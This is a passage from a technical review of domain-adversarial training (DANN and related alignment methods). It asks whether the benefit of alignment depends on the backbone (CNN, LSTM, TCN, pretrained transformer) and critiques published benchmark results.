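On HAR, DANN improves scores by about 20 points whichever rule is used. On HHAR, the same method on the same backbone gains 15 points with one rule and loses one point with another, and WISDM has a similar spread. The unadapted scores are approximate, because the gaps that Ragab and colleagues publish between the unadapted and target-trained scores differ from the actual differences between those scores by up to about three points. This discrepancy is too small to explain the 16-point spread on HHAR.

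How researchers choose settings matters when comparing convolutional and recurrent networks, because they rarely tune both equally. A group that developed a convolutional method would naturally spend more effort tuning it than tuning a recurrent one. If a study used target labels to choose one network's settings but not the other's, it could find a large difference between the two architectures where none exists.

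Chance also affects the results. AdaTime tests CoDATS and DANN as separate methods, but on a shared backbone both use a domain classifier with gradient reversal and have the same listed loss terms. With settings chosen by DEV, DANN scored 61.7% on HHAR and CoDATS scored 72.6%. Since two versions of nearly the same method can differ by 11 points, a difference of that size between two backbones is weak evidence that the architecture matters.

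#### The same three backbones in 2026

Ott and Mutschler (2026), in *CPDA*, propose a method that aligns how features develop over time, class by class and without a domain classifier. They compare it with 30 others on 13 datasets, using the same backbones as AdaTime (the small convolutional network, the residual network and the TCN). The table gives DANN's accuracy, which shows how much the convolutional backbones differ.

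| Backbone | HHAR | Sleep stages | uWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 76.9% | 73.1% | 85.1% |
| Residual network | 63.2% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| TCN | 73.2% | 46.3% | 84.6% |

On uWave, the residual network scored 33 points lower than the small convolutional network under the same adversarial training. That gap is larger than CoDATS's lead over R-DANN, which was 18 points on HAR and 20 on HHAR. Since two convolutional networks can differ this much, comparing a single convolutional network with a single LSTM is a poor basis for a general claim about convolution and recurrence.

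Ott and Mutschler also found that a convolutional network failed on uWave, as VRADA had. DSAN, which applies MMD class by class, scored 13.1% there with the small convolutional network, barely above guessing, and 91.9% with the TCN. Training can evidently collapse on this dataset without recurrent layers, so VRADA's 12.5% is weak evidence of a problem specific to recurrent networks.

### From adaptation to unseen environments

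Wilson, Cai, Tonutti, Ragab and their colleagues all gave the adaptation methods unlabelled data from the target, so their results may not carry over to a room or person absent from the training data. A backbone that matches a known target well could be no better than another at discarding the differences that will matter in an unknown one.

The evidence so far for source-only alignment doesn't compare convolutional and recurrent backbones. Rezakhani and colleagues tested only a recurrent network, and did not test it without the reversed gradient. Wilson and colleagues mention a system that recognises sleep stages from radio signals and uses an adversary for domain generalisation. Its backbone has both convolutional and recurrent layers, so even a large gain would not show which of them benefited. Many practical systems are such hybrids, and for them the question of which type adapts better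 may not have a clear meaning.

Luo and colleagues compared several networks in unseen basins, but only with data augmentation. Augmentation changes the training data, not the features, so a network that benefits from it may not benefit from a domain classifier.

### A two-by-two test

To measure whether the benefit of adversarial alignment depends on the backbone, we need four results from the same experiment, with each backbone trained both ordinarily and with alignment. The invented example below gives accuracy in a held-out room.

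| Backbone | Ordinary training | Adversarial alignment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| LSTM | 55% | 54% | −1 |

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two gains, which statisticians call the interaction:

$$(70-60)-(54-55)=11\text{ points}.$$

The CoDATS comparison is like this table without the 55%, the unadapted LSTM's score. Without that score, we can't tell whether adaptation helps the convolutional network more, even though its improvement from 60% to 70% looks like a clear win beside the adapted LSTM's 54%. If the unadapted LSTM had scored 44%, both networks would have gained 10 points and the interaction would be zero.

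The four results are comparable only if everything else is the same. Both backbones need the same source rooms and roughly the same number of weights, and should pass feature vectors of the same length to the same domain classifier. All four combinations, including the two with ordinary training, should get the same number of tuning trials, and the experimenter should choose all the settings using only source data. The domain classifier must not receive any recordings from the held-out room if the experiment is to test generalisation rather than adaptation. It would also help to train each backbone once on labelled recordings from that room, separately from the main test, to check that both can learn the task. If the LSTM reached only 58% even then, its failure to improve on 55% would be weak evidence about alignment.

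The gain varies so much that the experiment needs more than one held-out room. The experimenter should calculate the interaction for each room, averaged over random seeds, and then average over rooms. In the HAR results, which give a rough idea of how many rooms are needed, the convolutional network's gain had a standard deviation of about 22 points across the ten pairs of people. If the interaction varied as much from room to room, its average over four rooms would have a standard error of $22/\sqrt4=11$ points, as large as the effect in the example. An 80% chance of detecting an 11-point interaction at the 5% significance level would require more than 30 independent environments. Datasets of activities or gestures from many people can provide that many far more easily than Wi-Fi recordings from four rooms.

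## Why might the backbone change the result?

None of the comparisons so far measured the interaction between backbone and alignment, so there may be no effect to explain. Gradient reversal might still help some backbones more than others, for four plausible reasons. Researchers have measured parts of the mechanisms involved, but all four reasons are conjecture as explanations of a difference between backbones.

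### The path of the reversed gradient

If a convolutional network averages its filter responses over all the time steps to get $z$, each step receives 1/128 of the gradient at $z$ for a HAR recording and 1/315 for a uWave recording. An LSTM that uses its last state as $z$ sends the whole gradient to the last step. The gradient then passes back one step at a time, and each step multiplies it by some factor. The table shows how much of the gradient is left after it has passed through all the steps.

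| Steps | Equal share under average pooling | Left at 0.95 per step | Left at 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0078 | 0.0014 | 0.28 |
| 315 | 0.0032 | 0.0000001 | 0.04 |

When the gradient is multiplied by 0.95 at each step back in time, half of the LSTM's total gradient falls on the last 14 steps, which cover less than a third of a second of movement in HAR.

The LSTM's gates soften this effect. The factor along its memory vector is mainly the value of the forget gate, so an entry whose gate stays close to 1 can carry a gradient back a long way. But the network has to learn to keep the gates open. Developers often start the forget gate with a bias of 1, which gives a value of about 0.73, and at that value practically none of the gradient is left after 128 steps.

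*Why and when should you pool?* (Maini, Kolluru and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text from both ends, so the gradient has furthest to travel to the words in the middle. After training on 500 film reviews, the gradient in the middle was about $10^{-6}$ in size. With a lower starting bias, it was about $10^{-15}$ times the gradient at the ends. Pooling over all the states, by average, maximum or attention, made the gradient nearly equal at every position, because each state then has its own direct connection to the output.

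The gates opened as training continued, but not always soon enough. With only 1,000 training reviews, the LSTM without pooling fitted its training data using mostly the beginnings and ends of reviews, and its accuracy was 13–14% lower than with pooling. With 5,000 reviews, its accuracy matched that of average pooling.

It is less clear that a fading gradient harms alignment in particular. The label gradient follows the same path as the domain classifier's gradient and shrinks by the same factors, so the balance between them is unchanged. The gradient at a step also measures how much $z$ would change if the state at that step changed slightly. If the gradient is tiny at the early steps, the early part of the recording has little effect on $z$ and contributes little environment information that needs removing. A constant background signal is still present in the last few steps, where the gradient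 is strong. The problem should be worst when the informative part of a recording comes early, as in Wilson and colleagues' uWave data, where zeros fill the end of the shorter gestures. Even there, a fading gradient would make the gestures harder to learn with or without a domain classifier.

One result helps to separate the effect of the readout from that of recurrence. The TCN that Ott and Mutschler tested is convolutional, but it takes $z$ from its last time step, as many LSTMs do. With DANN, it was level with the small convolutional network on uWave and 27 points behind on sleep stages. Sleep recordings have 3,000 steps, and with filters of length $k$ this TCN's last output depends on only the final $6(k-1)+1$ of them. It would need filters about 500 steps long to cover a whole recording. But a simple form of MMD, which has no domain classifier, fell almost as far when the TCN replaced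 the small convolutional network, from 70.2% to 46.2%. Reading only the end of a long recording may well hurt performance, but these results don't suggest that it hurts adversarial methods much more than others.

An experimenter could test the explanation directly by training the same LSTM with three readouts (last state, average pooling and attention pooling), each with and without gradient reversal, on recordings of several lengths. If the path of the gradient matters for alignment, pooling should increase the gain from gradient reversal as well as accuracy, with the largest increases on long recordings.

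Equal gradients don't guarantee robustness, though. Maini and colleagues also added unrelated Wikipedia sentences to the reviews at test time, an artificial change of environment. Accuracy fell sharply without pooling and with average pooling, but much less with maximum or attention pooling. An experiment that compared only average pooling with no pooling could therefore miss a benefit of pooling.

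### Environment information in filters and states

A convolutional filter can discard some environment information at once, while a recurrent state may accumulate it. Suppose the background in a room adds a constant $b$ to every measurement. A filter that subtracts each measurement from the next removes it completely:

$$(x_{t+1}+b)-(x_t+b)=x_{t+1}-x_t.$$

A very simple recurrent unit updates its state by $h_t=0.95\,h_{t-1}+x_t$. If the background adds $b$ at every step, its total contribution to the state approaches $b/(1-0.95)=20b$. The same number also holds the unit's information about the activity, so a domain gradient that shrinks the state removes both the background and that information.

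This example overstates the advantage of convolution. A convolutional filter that averages neighbouring measurements keeps the background $b$, and an LSTM with several units can remove it by storing the previous measurement and subtracting it. Both networks can therefore represent a solution that doesn't depend on the background. The conjecture is that gradient reversal finds such a solution more easily when the environment information is in separate filters.

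Ragab and colleagues suggest a related reason for their LSTM's low scores, which is that LSTMs are worse at modelling local patterns and producing features that separate the classes, and struggle with long-term dependencies. They did not test any of this. Their example of a long series is the sleep data, but they ran the LSTM only on HAR, whose recordings have 128 steps. They also appear to have standardised the source and target data separately. If so, this removed any constant difference in signal level before the data reached either network, so such a difference can't explain the LSTM's scores.

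Local patterns seem to matter for these tasks. The filters in Ott and Mutschler's residual network are only one time step wide, so they can't detect a pattern that spans neighbouring steps. That may be why the network trailed the small convolutional network by 33 points on uWave with DANN. It trailed by 37 points with the simple form of MMD, so the weakness isn't specific to adversarial training.

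*Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (2025) covers a harder setting, in which the source and target may have different classes. A plain convolutional network did well in most cases, and adding layers in front of a convolutional network brought no improvement. Like the LSTM scores, these results show which features work well after adaptation but not how much adaptation improved them.

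A better test would be to freeze each backbone after training, with and without gradient reversal, and train two new classifiers on its features, one to predict the environment and the other the activity. If environment and activity are harder to separate in a recurrent state, then when gradient reversal lowers the environment classifier's accuracy, it should also lower the activity classifier's accuracy, and this second drop should be larger for the LSTM than for the convolutional network.

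### How far a shift can push an LSTM's state

In *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026) use control theory to define accumulation precisely. They treat a change of environment as a disturbance $d_t$ added to the input of a trained LSTM, and analyse how far it can shift the hidden state in the worst case.

They first approximate the LSTM by a linear system. Let $s_t$ contain all its memory and hidden vectors at time $t$. They record these states while the network runs, and find the matrices $A$ and $B$ that best predict each state from the one before:

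$$s_t\approx A s_{t-1}+Bx_t.$$

Subtracting the undisturbed system from the disturbed one gives the deviation $\delta_t$ that the shift causes:

$$\delta_t=A\delta_{t-1}+Bd_t.$$

The largest possible amplification, over disturbances of every frequency $\omega$, is

$$\Gamma=\max_\omega\ \sigma_{\max}\!\big(C(e^{i\omega}I-A)^{-1}B\big),$$

where $C$ picks out the last layer's hidden state and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If $\hat h_t$ is the hidden state under the shift, then

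$$\sum_t\lVert\hat h_t-h_t\rVert^2\le\Gamma^2\sum_t\lVert d_t\rVert^2.$$

For the simple recurrent unit above, $A=0.95$ and $B=C=1$, so $\Gamma=1/0.05=20$. A constant disturbance is the worst case and is amplified by this factor, while one that flips its sign at every step is multiplied by only $1/1.95$, or about 0.5. The subtracting filter removes a constant disturbance and doubles one that flips its sign at every step. A slow change of background is therefore the worst case for the recurrent unit but harmless to the filter, while rapid noise is worse for the filter.

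The team extends the bound to the prediction error by assuming that the output layer and the loss don't change too steeply. The bound held in all their tests, but it applies to the linear approximation rather than the LSTM itself, and they fitted that approximation to states from the test data.

#### The rejection layer

Termehchi and colleagues also use the linear system to make a trained LSTM less sensitive, without retraining it. Their added layer feeds a multiple of the previous state, $V\hat s_{t-1}$, back into the input. The deviation becomes

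$$\delta_t=(A+BV)\,\delta_{t-1}+BVs_{t-1}+Bd_t.$$

In the one-unit example, $V=-0.45$ reduces the factor from 0.95 to 0.5, which cuts the worst amplification from 20 to 2. But useful input enters the unit in the same way as the disturbance, so the response to a steady useful signal also falls tenfold. The middle term, $BVs_{t-1}$, represents this side effect. The method chooses $V$ by convex optimisation to keep the combined effect of the shift and the side effect small.

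Termehchi and colleagues tested the layer in a two-layer LSTM that predicts a building's electricity use over the next 24 hours from the previous 96. They used one year of hourly data from California and created the shifts artificially. When every disturbance had the same size and a random sign, the layer cut the mean squared error by 75% on average. When the sizes were also random, it cut the error by 59%. The typical error in kilowatts fell by roughly a half and a third, respectively.

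These shifts are more like sensor noise than a move to a new building, because they jump randomly from hour to hour and the correct forecast stays the same. The team also created a smoother, slower shift to test the bound, but did not report testing the layer on it. That shift would have been more relevant, since slow shifts are the ones that accumulate. The team also reported no results for the layer on undisturbed data, where its side effect would show.

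The analysis gives good reason to think that a shift can build up in a recurrent state, but it includes no convolutional network or domain classifier. A useful next experiment would be to calculate $\Gamma$ for LSTMs and convolutional networks trained on the same task, before and after gradient reversal, and check whether networks with a lower $\Gamma$ lose less accuracy in a held-out environment.

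### Normalisation and the balance of the contest

Some of the gain credited to gradient reversal may come from normalisation layers. Each block of AdaTime's small convolutional network includes batch normalisation, which subtracts each filter's mean response over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. LSTMs often have no such layer.

Suppose a filter's response averages 3 in the source and 5 in the target, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If the software normalises source and target batches separately, both averages become 0, and the difference disappears before the domain classifier receives the features. If it normalises one mixed batch, the averages still differ, at −0.7 and +0.7.

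An unadapted network receives no target data during training, so comparing it with an adapted one measures the combined effect of normalisation and gradient reversal. To separate the two, the experimenter can pass target data through the network during training but set the reversal weight to zero. Any gain over ordinary training then comes from normalisation. Running this control on both backbones, with and without normalisation layers, would show whether normalisation accounts for a difference between them. None of the comparisons in the previous section reports this control.

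The domain classifier may also suit one backbone better than another. If an LSTM learns more slowly than a convolutional network, the same domain classifier may become too strong for it early in training. A smaller classifier, or one with a lower learning rate, might fix this. An experimenter could check by tuning the domain classifier separately for each backbone, then measuring how much environment information remains in the frozen features.

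Methods without a domain classifier can also fail on a single backbone, as DSAN did when it collapsed on uWave. DANCE, another such method, adapts by grouping target samples with their neighbours. It scored 38.9% on uWave with Ott and Mutschler's small convolutional network and 82.2% with the TCN. The universal adaptation benchmark also found DANCE highly dependent on the backbone.

#### An LSTM trained against a different adversary

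Adversarial training can work well on LSTMs, at least in a form other than domain adaptation. *ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) trains an autoencoder on normal sensor data to detect anomalies. A second network, the mask generator, chooses time steps at which to replace the data with each sensor's average. It is trained to raise the autoencoder's error, with a penalty meant to limit the number of changes. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct both the original and the altered data.

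Hojjati and Armanfard tried four backbones, using the same type for both networks each time. The table shows each backbone's average score over ten datasets. The metric is VUS-PR, which summarises precision and recall over all alarm thresholds and allows for small timing errors; higher scores are better.

| Backbone | With the adversary | Without the mask generator |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.40 | 0.23 |
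| Convolutional | 0.39 | not reported |
| Transformer | 0.36 | not reported |
| Fully connected | 0.33 | not reported |

The LSTM gained 0.18 from the full method. When the generator produced masks but didn't adapt them to the autoencoder, the LSTM averaged 0.29, so most of the gain depended on training the two networks against each other. The convolutional version was almost as good overall and beat the LSTM on three of the ten datasets.

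Hojjati and Armanfard conclude that the gains from adversarial training aren't tied to a particular backbone. The table can't support that, because only the LSTM has a score without the adversary. The experiments also change both networks together, so a backbone could score well because it makes either a better detector or a more useful adversary.

Only a little of this transfers to DANN. ARTA has no environment labels or domain classifier, and it alters the input rather than aligning features, which makes it closer to adversarial augmentation. Its loss also compares the reconstruction with the data at every time step, whereas both of a DANN's losses are computed from a single vector $z$. As extra safeguards, ARTA trained the autoencoder alone for a few epochs before adversarial training began, and used spectral normalisation to limit how much each of the autoencoder's layers could amplify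 a change. ARTA's results still count against the broad claim that recurrent networks can't benefit from an adversary, and its safeguards would be worth trying in a recurrent DANN.

### Less room to improve

The CoDATS results on HAR suggested the last explanation, that a backbone that already performs well in a new environment has less to gain from alignment. Suppose alignment removes half of the errors caused by a change of room, whatever the backbone. If two networks would both score 100% without the change, one that scores 60% in the new room would gain 20 points from alignment, and one that scores 90% would gain 5.

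AdaTime's results for the small convolutional network show how much DANN's gain depends on the room for improvement. The table compares DANN's gain in F1 with that room, measured as the difference in F1 between the unadapted network and one trained on labelled target data. Ragab and colleagues chose DANN's settings using many target labels.

| Dataset | Gain from DANN | Available gain | Share achieved |
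|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 22.3 | 34.1 | 66% |
| Sleep stages | 9.1 | 20.4 | 45% |
| Machine faults | 11.6 | 26.9 | 43% |
| HHAR | 14.8 | 35.5 | 42% |
| WISDM | 13.8 | 49.4 | 28% |

DANN gained more points on WISDM than on sleep stages, but a much smaller share of the available improvement. These two measures could also give different results when comparing two backbones on one dataset. If the convolutional network scores much higher than the LSTM before alignment, it could gain fewer points even if alignment removes the same share of both networks' errors.

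This explanation predicts that the weaker backbone gains more from adversarial alignment. If convolutional networks gained more than LSTMs on tasks where they already do better without alignment, some other advantage would have to outweigh their smaller room for improvement.

A backbone with a low starting score may still have little to gain from adaptation, because it may do little better even when trained on labelled target data. Reporting the gain from adaptation both in points and as a share of the gain from labelled target data would help to identify such cases, though the share becomes unreliable when labelled data adds only a few points.

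The most direct test would compare backbones that are equally accurate before adaptation. An experimenter could reduce the number of filters in the convolutional network until its unadapted accuracy in the held-out environments matched the LSTM's, then apply gradient reversal to both. The runs used for matching should be separate from those used to measure the gain. Otherwise, a network that matched only because of an unlucky run would appear to improve when its accuracy returned to its usual level.

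## Does it help large pretrained transformers?

A transformer pretrained on a huge outside dataset usually starts with higher accuracy in a new environment than a network trained only on source data. If a smaller gap leaves less to gain, alignment should add little to such a model. Early results on text seemed to show this.

### Reviews and rumours

Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, added gradient reversal to BERT, a pretrained language transformer with 12 layers, and to DistilBERT, a smaller version with six. One task was to decide whether an Amazon review was positive, with books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as the environments. The other was to spot tweets about rumours, with five news events as the environments. Each model trained on all but one of a task's environments and was tested on the one left out.

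| Task and model | No domain classifier | Domain classifier on a lower layer | Domain classifier on the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT (accuracy) | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| Reviews, BERT (accuracy) | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Rumours, DistilBERT (F1) | 62.3% | 61.7% | 61.4% |
| Rumours, BERT (F1) | 63.3% | 62.8% | 62.5% |

No average changed by as much as a point, and seven of the eight fell. This form of domain adaptation favoured the adversarial versions, which trained on the test texts without their labels, while the plain models had no access to those texts.

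Wright and Augenstein conclude from two-dimensional plots of DistilBERT's features that the domain classifier made the features of different environments more alike. For the single model, the change on reviews was slight. On tweets the features became less spread out, which is not quite the same as overlapping. They did not check their conclusion by training a new domain classifier on the frozen features.

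They suggest that large pretrained transformers are already fairly robust to a change of domain. This is convincing for reviews, where DistilBERT scored 91.7% on validation data and 89.5% on new product categories, leaving little to recover. It is unconvincing for rumours, where F1 fell from 82.4% in validation to 62.3% on new events. Some of that drop may reflect how common rumours were in each event, but there still seems to be plenty of room for improvement, and gradient reversal recovered none of the drop.

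The adversarial signal was also very weak. Wright and Augenstein multiplied the domain loss by 0.003, following earlier work, whereas Ganin and Lempitsky's schedule raises the reversal weight almost to 1. In the earlier example of a single backbone weight, a factor of 0.003 would change the gradient only from 0.30 to 0.2994. Each batch also came from a single environment, so the domain classifier never had to distinguish between environments within a step.

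The signal was strong enough to have an effect, though. On tweets about the Germanwings crash, a domain classifier on the last layer lowered both models' F1 by more than five points, while one on a lower layer raised both scores slightly. This is one event out of five, but it suggests that placement can matter.

### Sentiment with frozen backbones

Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, left the large model untouched. They ran each text through a frozen backbone, then trained a small network, called an adapter, on the resulting vectors. Three backbones were versions of Qwen3-Embedding, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights. Another was FinBERT, a BERT model with 110 million weights and further training on financial text. (RoBERTa appears only in their main experiment, which has no unadapted score.)

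Tran and colleagues trained the adapter to classify sentiment in Yelp and Amazon reviews, with film reviews (SST-2) and financial news (Financial PhraseBank) as the targets. Besides ordinary training, they tried DANN, MMD and a contrastive loss, which pulls together source texts with the same sentiment and pushes apart those with different sentiment. The table gives macro-F1 on financial news for all six settings.

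| Setting | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

On film reviews, DANN changed the score by between −1.8 and +0.1 points. Tran and colleagues therefore propose that adaptation helps when the backbone doesn't already cover the target's kind of text. When the backbone does cover it, they propose that DANN does harm by erasing useful financial structure from FinBERT's features.

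The idea is sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The financial test set had only 93 texts. The 8B scores are averages of three runs, with standard deviations as high as 0.118. Every other number in the table comes from a single run, including FinBERT's loss of 10.6 points under DANN, which amounts to about ten texts. Adding MMD to DANN brought FinBERT's score back to 0.891, which is hard to explain if DANN destroys its financial knowledge.

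The gains for the smallest backbone are also less clear than they look. Answering "positive" every time would score about 0.38, so the unadapted model, at 0.309, had failed as a classifier. The contrastive loss, which uses no financial text, improved its score more than DANN did.

The 8B model fits the proposal worst. It scored 0.428 when its adapter started from scratch on financial news with all three losses, but 0.944 with the same backbone and losses when the adapter had first been adapted to film reviews. The frozen features evidently contained what the task needed, and the order of training mattered far more than any adaptation loss. A low score without adaptation is therefore poor evidence that pretraining did not cover the target domain.

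A widely used release of FinBERT was fine-tuned on labelled sentences from Financial PhraseBank. If Tran and colleagues used that release, its score of 0.902 may also partly reflect earlier training on the dataset it was tested on.

### The same speech features, a different adversary

*Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using speech. Kaloga and Kodrasi trained small networks on frozen features from two pretrained speech transformers, HuBERT for recognising emotions and wav2vec 2.0 for detecting Parkinson's disease. They compared DANN and CDAN with DALN, which has no separate domain classifier. They gave all three methods access to unlabelled target recordings and chose every setting on source data.

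DALN uses the label classifier as the adversary. It puts the predicted class probabilities for a batch into a matrix, one row per recording, and computes the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. With two recordings and two classes, the norm is 2 if the predictions are confident and different, 1.41 if they are confident and identical, and 1 if both are 50:50. The adversarial loss is the source norm minus the target norm, divided by the batch size. The classifier is trained to increase this difference, and gradient reversal trains the feature network to reduce it.

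The table shows the average change from an unadapted network over three seeds. Changes are in points of recall averaged across classes for emotions, and in points of accuracy for Parkinson's.

| Task and change of environment | DANN | CDAN | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, another English dataset | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |
| Emotions, another language | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |
| Emotions, added noise | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
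| Parkinson's, added noise | +10.2 | +10.7 | +14.6 |

In the most extreme case, from French to German, DANN lowered the score by 25.6 points, while DALN raised it by 13.2 on the same frozen features. If pretraining had already dealt with the differences between environments, DALN would not have helped either. So DANN's failures on emotions are due more to DANN than to pretraining.

They don't show that DANN's signal was too weak, however, and it may have been too strong. Kaloga and Kodrasi tuned how quickly DANN's reversal weight rose, but under every option it ended at 0.46 or higher, while CDAN and DALN could use weights as low as 0.1. DALN's loss also rewards confident and varied predictions on the target data, which could help without making the environments more alike.

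DANN can still work well on a pretrained audio transformer, as it did on most devices in Dileep and colleagues' tests on acoustic scenes.

### Pretraining or the transformer?

None of these experiments separates pretraining from the transformer architecture, because every backbone had both. Vision researchers have varied one at a time.

In *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional ResNet with and without DANN, starting from either random or pretrained weights. These figures are averages over the six transfers they report for each dataset.

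| Dataset | Random start, ordinary | Random start, DANN | Pretrained, ordinary | Pretrained, DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 15.3% | 29.1% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Office-Home | 9.7% | 9.3% | 53.8% | 53.6% |
| DomainNet | not reported | not reported | 32.1% | 42.5% |

On Office-31, pretraining cut DANN's gain from 14 points to 1.5 in networks that were not transformers. Most of the 14 points came from the two transfers between webcam and DSLR photographs, where the pretrained network already scored about 95%. DANN can still help after pretraining, since the pretrained network gained 10 points on DomainNet. But Office-Home shows that a large error remaining after pretraining doesn't guarantee a gain.

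*UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) compared five architectures of similar size, all pretrained on the same ImageNet images. On the transfer from photographs to clip art, the best adaptation method improved on ordinary training by 20% with ResNet-50 (about 9 percentage points), compared with 10% and 7% with the transformers DeiT and Swin (about 5 and 4 points). Architecture therefore seems to matter even when pretraining is equal, although the adaptation settings may have favoured ResNet-50 because they came from the methods' original papers, most of which used it.

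Attention may not be the reason for the smaller gains. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, scored 50.8% on this transfer without adaptation, the same as DeiT and six points more than ResNet-50. Kalluri and colleagues link the smaller gains to how well a backbone performs on a new domain before adaptation. Testing a transformer without pretraining would help to isolate the effect of the architecture, and the next section covers one trained from scratch on Wi-Fi data.

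They also compared ResNet-50 models pretrained on different datasets, using a million images each time. The task was to recognise birds in drawings after training on photographs. They tried four adaptation methods, including ToAlign.

| Pretraining images | No adaptation | ToAlign | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 58.8% | 67.5% | 8.7 |
| Mixed objects | 50.2% | 62.8% | 12.6 |
| Places | 40.8% | 55.3% | 14.5 |

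All four methods raised accuracy least after pretraining on wildlife, even though Kalluri and colleagues had removed the bird species used in the test. This is the best evidence that relevant pretraining provides some of the benefit of alignment, though adaptation still added several points. On a different task, recognising places in Asia after training on places in the United States, all four methods lowered accuracy after every kind of pretraining.

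### Pretraining as a substitute for alignment

Pretraining can help in a new environment even if the model's features still reveal where the data came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models pretrained on microscope images of tissue. Their features predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer, and misclassified images tended to be confused with others from the same hospital. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tried to remove hospital differences from the features of six such models after pretraining, using ComBat, which corrects each hospital's shift and scale, and found limited and inconsistent gains.

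The most relevant test for an unseen environment used no target data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a vision transformer pretrained to match images with captions. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP matched each test image to a caption naming its correct class. They then reported accuracy separately for well-matched and poorly matched images, averaged over five datasets.

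| Training | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Labelled data from every environment | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the source environments made CLIP perform worse in new ones, and aligning the source environments with CORAL did not fix this. CLIPood, which keeps the model close to its pretrained state, did much better. For a developer with a strong pretrained model, preserving what it learned in pretraining seems more likely to help than aligning the source environments. However, CORAL has no domain classifier, so DANN might have given a different result.

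The claim that pretraining has covered everything is also weaker for poorly matched images, where labelled data would have added 29 points and CORAL added none.

Some methods use a pretrained model as a fixed reference. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) trains a smaller detector to imitate the features of DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, on both source and target images, without having to match the two sets to each other. More pretraining does not always help. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) found that continuing a language model's pretraining on unlabelled reviews and comments did not help.

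### Separating the two explanations

What pretraining already covered explains well why adversarial adaptation made little difference on product and film reviews. It doesn't explain the results on rumours, emotions or CLIP's poorly matched images, where much of the error remained. On rumours, the adversarial signal may have been too weak or applied in the wrong place, but DANN's results on emotions suggest that a stronger signal may only do more damage. Where to apply the signal is also an open question in vision. *RT-DATR* (2025), a detection transformer, aligns local regions and individual objects instead of whole images, to preserve information that whole-image alignment could lose.

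To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary coverage and signal separately. They could pretrain two copies of one transformer on equal amounts of text, including material like the target's for only one copy. They would then train each copy with several reversal weights, from 0 to 1, and with the domain classifier attached to a lower, middle or last layer. A new, stronger domain classifier, trained on the frozen features, would measure how much environment information remained. A separate run with target labels would show how much accuracy could improve.

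| Environment information | Accuracy in the new environment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with a stronger or better-placed signal | Rises | The original signal was too weak or badly placed |
| Falls | Flat, with little to gain | Pretraining had covered the variation |
| Falls | Flat or lower, with much to gain | Alignment was the wrong remedy, or removed class information |
| Stays | Flat | The adversary failed to change the features |

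If the benefit of alignment depends on what pretraining covered, the copy pretrained without target-like text should also gain more from alignment than the copy pretrained with it. Repeating the experiment with a convolutional network, and with both architectures starting from random weights, would separate the effect of pretraining from that of the transformer architecture.

A first version of the experiment could run Tran and colleagues' adapter on plain BERT and FinBERT, which share an architecture and differ mainly in their exposure to financial text. It would need no new pretraining and would use several seeds and a few thousand financial sentences that neither model has trained on.

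## When does alignment fail to beat ordinary training?

In nearly all of DANN's successes so far, the network trained on unlabelled data from the target environment. When researchers withhold those data and tune ordinary training as carefully as the alternatives, DANN's advantage often disappears. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) provides the best-known demonstration with its test suite, DomainBed.

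### DomainBed and its rules for choosing a model

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of domain generalisation methods, but had tested them with different networks and datasets, often without saying how they chose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods under identical conditions on seven image datasets. They held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

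They argue that a method is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings, and they compared three rules for doing so.

- Source validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on validation data from all the source environments.
- Leave-one-source-out holds out each source environment in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out sources, and retrains on all of them.
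- The oracle uses labels from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited it to one look per combination of settings, at the end of training, and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets for ordinary training and the four alignment methods.

| Method | Source validation | Leave-one-source-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
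| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
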